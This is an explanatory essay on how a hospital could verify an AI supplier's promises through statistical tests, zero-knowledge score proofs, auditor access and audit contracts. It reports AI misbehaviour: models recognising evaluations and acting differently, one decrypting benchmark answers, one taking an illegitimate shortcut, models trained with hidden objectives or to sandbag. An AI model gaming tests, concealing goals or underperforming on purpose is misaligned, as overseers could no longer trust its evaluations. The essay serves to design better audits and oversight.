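The bound applies only if the notes in use come from the same source as the notes in the test. People who want the model to fail break this condition. For example, a patient who wants the summary to omit a history of opioid misuse might slip a sentence into a letter that goes into the record. A random test measures the model's average performance, so it can miss the one sentence the patient needs. A model that fails on one note in a billion would pass almost any random test, but it would fail every time for someone who found that note and kept using it.

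Ordinary changes at the hospital can do as much damage. Suppose version X omits an allergy from 1 in 100,000 notes about adults and 1 in 100 notes about children. The hospital had no children's ward when it ran the test, so the model had a 90 percent chance of making no omissions in the 10,000 notes tested. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and a tenth of its notes are about children, the failure rate rises to about 10 in 10,000. That is more than three times the bound that the test seemed to establish, even though the supplier has not changed the model or lied about it.

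The contract can deal with the second problem by giving each result an expiry date and requiring a new test on fresh notes whenever the hospital changes how it uses the model. Repeated random tests don't solve the first problem, so the hospital also has to pay people to attack the model. If they find no weakness, that result can't be converted into a bound like 3/*n*, because they don't pick their attacks at random from the ones a real attacker might use.

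### Committing to the model before seeing the questions

A supplier that has the test notes can train version X on them until it gets every one right. Version X's score is then very weak evidence of how it handles other notes.

Published tests are especially weak evidence, even when the supplier is honest. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to such tests leak into academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories, where a model can come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

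Even if the questions are secret, a supplier that can retake the test may pass by chance. A model that fails on one note in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 notes without a failure. If the supplier submits five versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent. As with training runs, the contract can require the supplier to register every attempt, and the auditor should use fresh notes each time. With *k* attempts, the bound on the failure rate becomes ln(20*k*)/*n*, so five attempts raise it from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*.

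The main remedy is for the supplier to commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so that it can't adapt the model to those questions. The supplier can still prepare for every question the auditor might choose, so this works only if the auditor draws from a large or new collection. If the auditor always picks from the same 2,000 notes, the supplier will eventually have trained the model on all of them.

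The hospital also needs evidence that the answers came from the committed weights and not from a better model. An attested benchmark run can provide this evidence if the hospital trusts the chip, while a zero-knowledge proof can do so without that trust.

### How zkLLMPoT proves a test score

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a system of this kind, published in October 2026. Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, it proves nothing about the training steps. It proves the score that a finished model gets on the auditor's questions:

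1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The supplier turns the model's public design and the scoring rule into a fixed list of calculations.
2. The supplier commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The supplier runs the model on them and commits to the score and to the intermediate values in each layer.
5. As in a proof of inference, the supplier proves each layer's calculations with sumcheck and lookup tables, from the last layer to the first.
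6. The auditor checks that each layer's proof connects to the next, recomputes the public tables, and accepts if every check succeeds and the score is in the agreed range.

The auditor learns the score but nothing else about the weights. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof took less than half a second in every case. The supplier must also commit to the weights, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest, but it can reuse that commitment in later audits.

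These times are uncertain because Liang and colleagues measured the model's main operations separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the results. For the larger models, they partly estimated some of those results. Each time covers one text of 512 tokens, which is short for a hospital record. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts, proving a test of 3,000 notes of this length on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about four and a half days on one GPU. That would be acceptable for a test whose results take doctors 250 hours to read.

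The proof also covers a quantised copy of the weights. As with attested audits, the contract should therefore require the hospital's summaries to come from the version that was tested.

The scoring rule matters more. By default, the score measures how well the model predicts a given text, and one of the suggested safety checks measures the probability it assigns to a set of correct refusals. Both are easy to calculate inside a proof. But the model writes its summaries for the hospital without being given the right answer, and the hospital cares whether a doctor would find those summaries dangerous.

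A model can improve on one kind of text while getting worse on another. Liang and colleagues cite earlier results in which further training on specialist text reduced a model's prediction error on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised the error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical writing would have certified the improvement without detecting the increased error on the original kind of text. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or fitness for use.

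### Models that recognise tests

A supplier that commits to a model before seeing the test questions can't adapt the model to them, but the model could still behave differently because the questions look like a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family. The experiment shows only what models can do when asked, and a model that answers correctly may never raise the question unprompted.

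Models can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of the distinction, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would show it. An auditor therefore can't rule out test recognition by reading what the model wrote.

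Models are increasingly recognizing when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do, and experiments have given conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The work covered a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls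 the results very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

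This may explain some of the disagreement, since peralice's added sentence also named what the benchmark measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives similar evidence for the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when, in its written reasoning, it treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Other research summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that when reasoning models write that they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour.

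Removing such statements doesn't necessarily remove the effect either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use, then suppressed every statement about being tested that they could detect. The gap between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other.

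A buyer needs to know the size and direction of the gap for the model in the contract, but suppliers rarely publish either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema complains that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

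### What a pass is worth

Suppose one model in five would break the contract's safety limit in real use, and a test passes 95 percent of the safe models and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has about a 2.6 percent chance of being unsafe. Now suppose half of the unsafe models recognise the test and pass it as often as the safe ones do. The chance that a passing model is unsafe rises to about 12 percent.

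In the enforcement condition, the detection rate falls from 90 percent to 47.5 percent while the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. The penalty needed to make the supplier do $1 million of safety work therefore doubles, from about $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the bound of 3/*n* shrinks as the test gets longer but only limits how often the model fails in tests.

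If models do worse in tests than in use, as Hsu and Arnesen found, the error hurts the supplier instead. An honest supplier could owe a penalty for failures its customers would never see. The contract could let a supplier that fails the test present results from real use before it has to pay.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A contract that requires a certificate by 1 March should state what happens if the auditor refuses to issue one. Otherwise, the supplier could argue that it had done everything the contract required.

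The hospital has a better option than most buyers because it can grade real work. It can let the model summarise notes as usual, then have doctors check a random sample. The model has no test to recognise, since every note is real and nobody has yet decided which ones to check. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use, and a contract could set a limit on that gap.

Sampling real notes works worst for the dangers that matter most. If a particular emergency arises in one note in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 notes has a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it. The hospital would have to invent examples, which a model is likely to recognise as tests. The policy institute IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after deployment, which makes sense for behaviour that a buyer can't sample in time.

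### When the test needs a doctor

Even with a real note and a real summary, someone has to decide whether an omission was dangerous. Leaving out a penicillin allergy is probably dangerous, while leaving out a decades-old rash from a sticking plaster probably isn't. There is no agreed way to calculate this, so the contract has to rely on doctors' judgements.

Doctors reviewing the summaries will miss some dangerous omissions, which weakens the bound. If a doctor notices only 80 percent of them, 10,000 apparently clean summaries give a bound of 3.75 in 10,000 instead of 3. False alarms can be a bigger problem when real failures are rare. Suppose the model makes one dangerous omission in 10,000 summaries, and the doctor wrongly flags one good summary in 1,000. Out of 10,000 summaries, the doctor will flag about ten good ones and one bad one. A second doctor should therefore check every flagged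 summary without knowing the first doctor's verdict.

Safety is harder to prove when the test data is private. Suppose the supplier has tested version X at another hospital, where doctors judged the summaries harmless, and wants to prove this without revealing the patients' notes. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model's arithmetic was correct, but it can't verify the doctors' judgment, because that isn't a calculation.

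*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies this problem in general. It treats the doctor as an oracle, an outside source that a computation can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. A laboratory experiment or a database could also be an oracle. The paper proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every computation that consults an oracle, even if both sides may take much longer on the proof than the computation takes.

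The argument uses a table with *m* columns and 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows, filled with random zeros and ones. The oracle will reveal any entry. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros and keeps secret which one. Anyone who knows the row can check it by asking the oracle for its *m* entries, but nobody could find it by searching if the table is large.

About 37 percent of such tables have no row of zeros. With one of these, a cheat can pick any row, pretend the oracle answered "zero" every time, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. It then sends the same messages an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. The verifier can expose the cheat only by asking the real oracle about that row, so it has to find out which row the cheat picked. Any verifier that reliably catches cheats must therefore also learn which row an honest prover is keeping secret.

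In the same way, if the supplier could invent the doctors' verdicts, the hospital could catch it only by showing those notes to a doctor. The theorem rules out a method of private proof that works in every case, but a private proof may still be possible in some cases, since real doctors' verdicts aren't random. The theorem also covers debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

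Chiesa and colleagues also found that the problem can be avoided if the oracle signs its answers. At the other hospital, a doctor would sign each verdict together with the note and summary it refers to. The supplier could then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signed verdict of "harmless" for every summary in the test. Our hospital would need only the doctors' public keys to check the proof, and would never have to ask a doctor to review a note again. This works for every oracle-aided computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. Checking the proof would also be much quicker than repeating the computation.

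The hospital now has to trust the doctors to sign only verdicts they believe and to keep their signing keys safe. The signatures also don't prove that the supplier disclosed every verdict. A supplier with 12,000 verdicts could leave out the 2,000 worst and present a perfect set of 10,000. To prevent this, the auditor should number the notes before the doctors start, and the proof should include a verdict for every number.

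### The cost of checking

Most of these tests are expensive because they take up doctors' time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of human checking will also limit how much the economy can gain from AI. In their model, computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate work, but the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

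Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. The most dangerous tasks are the ones that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because a company can profit from deploying an unchecked system while other people bear much of the risk. They point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits their theory, but mistakes in those areas also usually do little harm, so the pattern doesn't show that low checking costs were the reason.

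The argument is too strong because the hospital doesn't have to check every summary. Suppose a summary costs 2 cents to produce and saves the hospital $4, and a doctor's check costs $10. Checking every summary would turn a gain of $3.98 per summary into a loss of about $6, but checking one in twenty costs 50 cents per summary and leaves a gain of about $3.48. The sample needed to support a given bound on the failure rate also doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. If the notes stay similar, 3,000 checked summaries with no failures support the same bound whether the model goes on to write 100,000 summaries or 100 million.

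The argument is much stronger when the hospital cares about the total number of failures. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 100 deadly omissions per 100 million summaries, doctors would have to read 3 million summaries and find no such omission, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. For rare and terrible failures, checking has to grow with use, and Catalini and colleagues are right that people may not be able to do enough of it.

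Their model also ties verification closely to human time, but buyers can share the result of a check. If 3,000 signed verdicts on version X cost $30,000, a thousand hospitals could rely on them for $30 each, provided their notes resemble the ones in the test. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification and reliable reference data as public goods. Proofs like zkLLMPoT's can show in half a second that someone calculated a score correctly, but a person still has to decide whether the score measures anything important.

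Having one AI model check another can save human time, but Catalini and colleagues argue that this "manufactures false confidence", because the models may have the same blind spots. If each of two checkers misses 10 percent of dangerous omissions, only 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent do when they miss the same ones. The hospital can find out which case is closer to the truth by having doctors reread a random sample of the summaries that both checkers approved. This can prevent false confidence about common errors, but for very rare ones the sample would again have to be enormous.

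Catalini and colleagues also predict that fewer people will be able to check work well, because people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts. Junior doctors who never summarise a record may never learn what a bad summary leaves out. That seems plausible in medicine, but the hospital could have junior doctors read the random sample and a senior doctor check the summaries they reject and some of those they pass.

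## How much access does an auditor need, and who checks the auditor?

Doctors can judge a summary without the supplier's help, but most other checks in the hospital's contract need something that only the supplier has. A backdoor scanner needs the weights, and a search for unlicensed notes needs the training records. The supplier won't show these to every customer, though it might show them to one auditor. The hospital must decide how much the auditor needs to see and on what grounds to trust the auditor's report.

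### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probability the model assigns to each word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the supplier built and runs the model.

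The table lists fine-tuning separately because a supplier can offer it through an API without revealing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Promises it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send test notes and read the summaries | Error rates on stated inputs; weak evidence of which model is running |
| Activations and weights | Compute fingerprints, scan for backdoors, search for inputs that cause failures | "Version X"; stronger evidence about "no backdoor" |
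| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further and see what it can then do | That the supplier removed a dangerous ability |
| Documents, logs and staff | Read training data, code and internal test results; interview engineers | "Licensed data", the training procedure and the supplier's precautions |

An auditor needs both the weights and the documents, because the weights don't show who licensed a note, and the documents alone don't show whether they describe the model the hospital uses.

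### The case against queries alone

An auditor who queries the service tests the model and its filters together. If the summaries look safe, the model may be safe, or a filter may be catching its mistakes. In the second case, unsafe summaries could get through if the supplier later loosens the filter.

Failures are also harder to find without the weights. An auditor who has them can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, using a calculation similar to the one that adjusts the weights in training. Otherwise, the auditor has to guess, or design an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were designed on open models.

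Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes support a claim that the model *won't* do something. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells liberal and conservative users what each wants to hear. Even if every answer the auditor collects is balanced, another question might bring out the bias. But if the model's activations held no information about the user's politics, the model would have no basis for tailoring its answers. In practice, an auditor who finds no such information may have used a detector too weak to find it, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

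Fine-tuning tests whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only suppressed it. In work that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety measures.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system actually behaves. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The hospital needs to query the live service in any case, because weights examined in the supplier's office might belong to another model. A fingerprint can link the examined weights to the live service.

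### Four teams and a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic tested how much access matters. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim. They gave it documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever would score highly according to the documents, including things that its training had never rewarded.

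Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret.

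This is suggestive, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that the team without the weights would be the one to fail. The design also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, since the same teams had both. A supplier might well agree to share one and refuse the other.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools had other AI models write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model, which requires only query access. People might make better use of internal access than that agent did, but the result weakens the argument that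 an auditor must have the weights.

How the model learned the behaviour also mattered a lot. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder still. Marks and colleagues used documents, so their teams may have faced one of the easier cases, and a supplier with something to hide could choose a training method that makes audits harder.

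*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers models that deliberately do badly on tests, but it used only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. The team couldn't repeat the exercise because it would already have known the answers. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but the researchers who tried them already knew which models were underperforming. AI agents could repeat such an exercise many times and produce the error rates a court would want, although according to the paper, people were still better at detection a year ago.

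### Secrecy and security

The risk of theft gives developers reasons to refuse deep access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit for free. A thief could also remove the safeguards, so the theft of a powerful model is a national security problem. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

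Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do their work without taking anything away. The supplier can let them run their own analyses through a restricted interface, or have them work at its offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already protect the secrets that financial auditors see. The supplier's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

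A restricted interface is hard to design, though. An auditor who learns from it that an activation is 2 and that the activation multiplied by a weight is 6 can work out that the weight is 3. With enough such answers, an auditor could reconstruct much of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest having someone settle disputes over particular requests.

Suppliers also have a less respectable reason to refuse, which is that a thorough audit may find a fault that embarrasses them or makes them liable. An auditor's promise of secrecy won't remove that worry if the auditor has to report the fault to the hospital.

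### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

The auditor also has to keep the test questions secret from the supplier. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried out a way to protect both sides. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server for their own files. Anthropic's held the model and the institute's held the test questions. Each also provided a fake version with the same format.
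2. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake files, and attached rules for what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run.
3. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and the rules. They approved and signed everything that would run, without seeing each other's real files.
4. The real files travelled in encrypted form to an isolated environment with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. Attestation let both sides check that it would run only the approved software.
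5. The test ran, the researcher who had started it received the results, and the environment shut down and erased what was left.

Both sides used public stand-ins for their secret files. The model was GPT-2, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it revealed nothing new about a model's safety. The setup also let the researcher see the model's full architecture.

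The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the computer needed only 71 seconds. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent from isolating the GPU, so the main burden was on human attention. At that rate, 200 different experiments, each with its own approval, would take more than 90 hours. The process therefore suits a fixed benchmark much better than the exploratory searching that uncovered the hidden objective. The supplier can also veto any code it dislikes.

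OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot that used real secrets. The auditing nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers did not see the weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the replies. The tests ran on Google's own cloud, so their secrecy depended on the hardware keeping Google out.

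### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

This access is useless if the auditor doesn't report what it finds. The best evidence on whether auditors do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these factories for two years.

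The system had sensible rules on paper. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors detected only about 12 percent of them.

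The experimenters randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

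Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors. In response, average plant emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

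The experiment tested the four features as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features support one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings help less if plants can keep rehiring the most lenient auditor.

### What AI audits have borrowed

AI audits mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. Developers usually choose their own auditors and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors may depend on developers for money as well as access. For example, the research group METR investigated this year's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI was implicated, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports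 that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. This shows how hard it is to investigate a large developer without its help, though it doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid depending on a single client, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body that would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as one does for the auditors of American public companies. These ideas are good, but Gujarat already had licences and limits on long auditor-client relationships, and they didn't stop the false reports. Stopping developers from paying their auditors directly comes closest to the successful reform, and Brundage and colleagues called for progress on this by the end of 2026.

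A standard rule is that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Paying auditors for accuracy doesn't break this rule, because it rewards agreement with a second measurement, whether the result is favorable or not. But it requires a second measurement that people trust, which is easier to get for smoke than for a model's hidden objective.

One way to check an auditor is to give it a model with a known fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A neutral body could likewise send the auditor a doctored copy of version X one time in five. An auditor who did no work and always reported "nothing found" would have an 89 percent chance of missing at least one doctored model in ten assignments. Honest auditors would miss some too, so pay should depend on their average performance.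 The doctored models would have to be new, since auditors could learn to recognise published ones like AuditBench's.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can both report that they found no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

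| Level | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries, word probabilities and a little internal information, usually for a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and data, and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
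| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

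In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor takes the supplier's statements about training largely on trust, so the audit would give the hospital almost no support for the promise that the data was licensed. AAL-2 would include samples of the data and logs. But it assumes that the supplier isn't actively deceiving the auditor, which a hospital can't assume if it suspects its supplier of secretly swapping models.

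An audit may also cover the wrong system. Developers keep many versions of a model, including ones fine-tuned for particular customers, and a favourable report on the main product may not apply to other versions, such as the hospital's. The hospital could share the cost of a general audit with the supplier's other customers, then pay for a smaller audit of whatever differs in its own version.

### Laws on independent verifiers

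Illinois has gone furthest. The governor signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual independent audits it requires begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the audit requirement applies to developers that build leading models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

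That right of access is strong, but each developer still hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own plan for catastrophic risks, which has little to do with drug allergies. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September that California's governor had signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for approving independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Stan reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or carrying out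 audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition. OpenAI has backed a federal measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

None of this gives the hospital an audit of its own service. It has to write that into the contract.

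### What an audit clause must specify

The hospital and its supplier can copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law.

| Term | What the hospital's clause could require |
|---|---|
| Auditor | A neutral body picks the auditor at random from an agreed list, and both parties pay a fixed fee into a joint account beforehand |
| Access | Queries to the live service, tests on the weights, training records, access logs and interviews with engineers |
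| Timing | An audit before the service starts, one every year, and one after any major change; the supplier answers requests within five working days |
| Surprise checks | The auditor may test the live service without notice, and a second auditor repeats a random fifth of the checks |
| Model version | The report lists fingerprints of the weights, prompt and filters, and lapses when any of them changes |
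| Publication | The hospital receives the full report and the public a summary; the supplier may correct facts but not edit conclusions |
| Refusal | If the supplier withholds evidence without good reason, the parties presume that it would have shown a breach |

Surprise checks matter because a supplier that knows the date can prepare. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly only on that day. Similarly, a supplier could run version X during audit week and a cheaper model for the rest of the year.

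The rule that a report lapses when the system changes needs an exception for small changes, or correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues say that experts haven't yet agreed on which changes should require one. The parties could let the auditor approve small changes after a short test and require a full audit only for new weights.

The audit report should also state its level of assurance, what the auditor did not examine, and which requests the supplier refused. Otherwise, a judge could think "we found no unlicensed data" covers records the auditor never saw.

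The contract's term on refusing to provide evidence is the one most likely to decide a dispute. As with the duty to report a backdoor, hiding the evidence must cost the supplier at least as much as revealing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, as financial auditing standards already provide, and the hospital's clause extends this approach to the court. A supplier that trained on unlicensed notes would owe the same amount whether it showed the records or hid them.

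An honest supplier may have good reasons to refuse a request, such as a duty to protect another customer's data. The clause should therefore let a neutral expert rule on the objection within days and order another form of access where one exists, such as an inspection at the supplier's offices or a test in an isolated environment. The presumption would apply only if the supplier also refused this alternative access.

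## What do real AI contracts promise, and could a court check it?

The hospital and its contract are invented, but the US government has spent much of 2026 writing a real AI clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft in March, revised it in June and issued a final version that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. All three versions are numbered 552.239-7001. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, so we can see which promises suppliers resisted and how far GSA gave way.

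The final version is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before the usual rulemaking. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) explains that GSA's buyers may use a class deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation.

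The company that signs the contract often isn't the model's developer. A consulting firm might sell an agency a document tool built on someone else's model. Much of the dispute was about what such a firm can know or control.

The table compares the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the two later versions. The June wording comes from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which quotes it at length. The table's account of the final text is based on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

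| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a neutral, truthful system | The system "must be" neutral and truthful | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents and "any known non-adherence" to the clause | A "material violation" of the clause |
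| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor is responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" at due diligence |
| Changes that make the model worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | The same | Notice within 7 days, for material changes |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
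| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank for the contracting officer | 25 percent of the affected order |

### Promises about data

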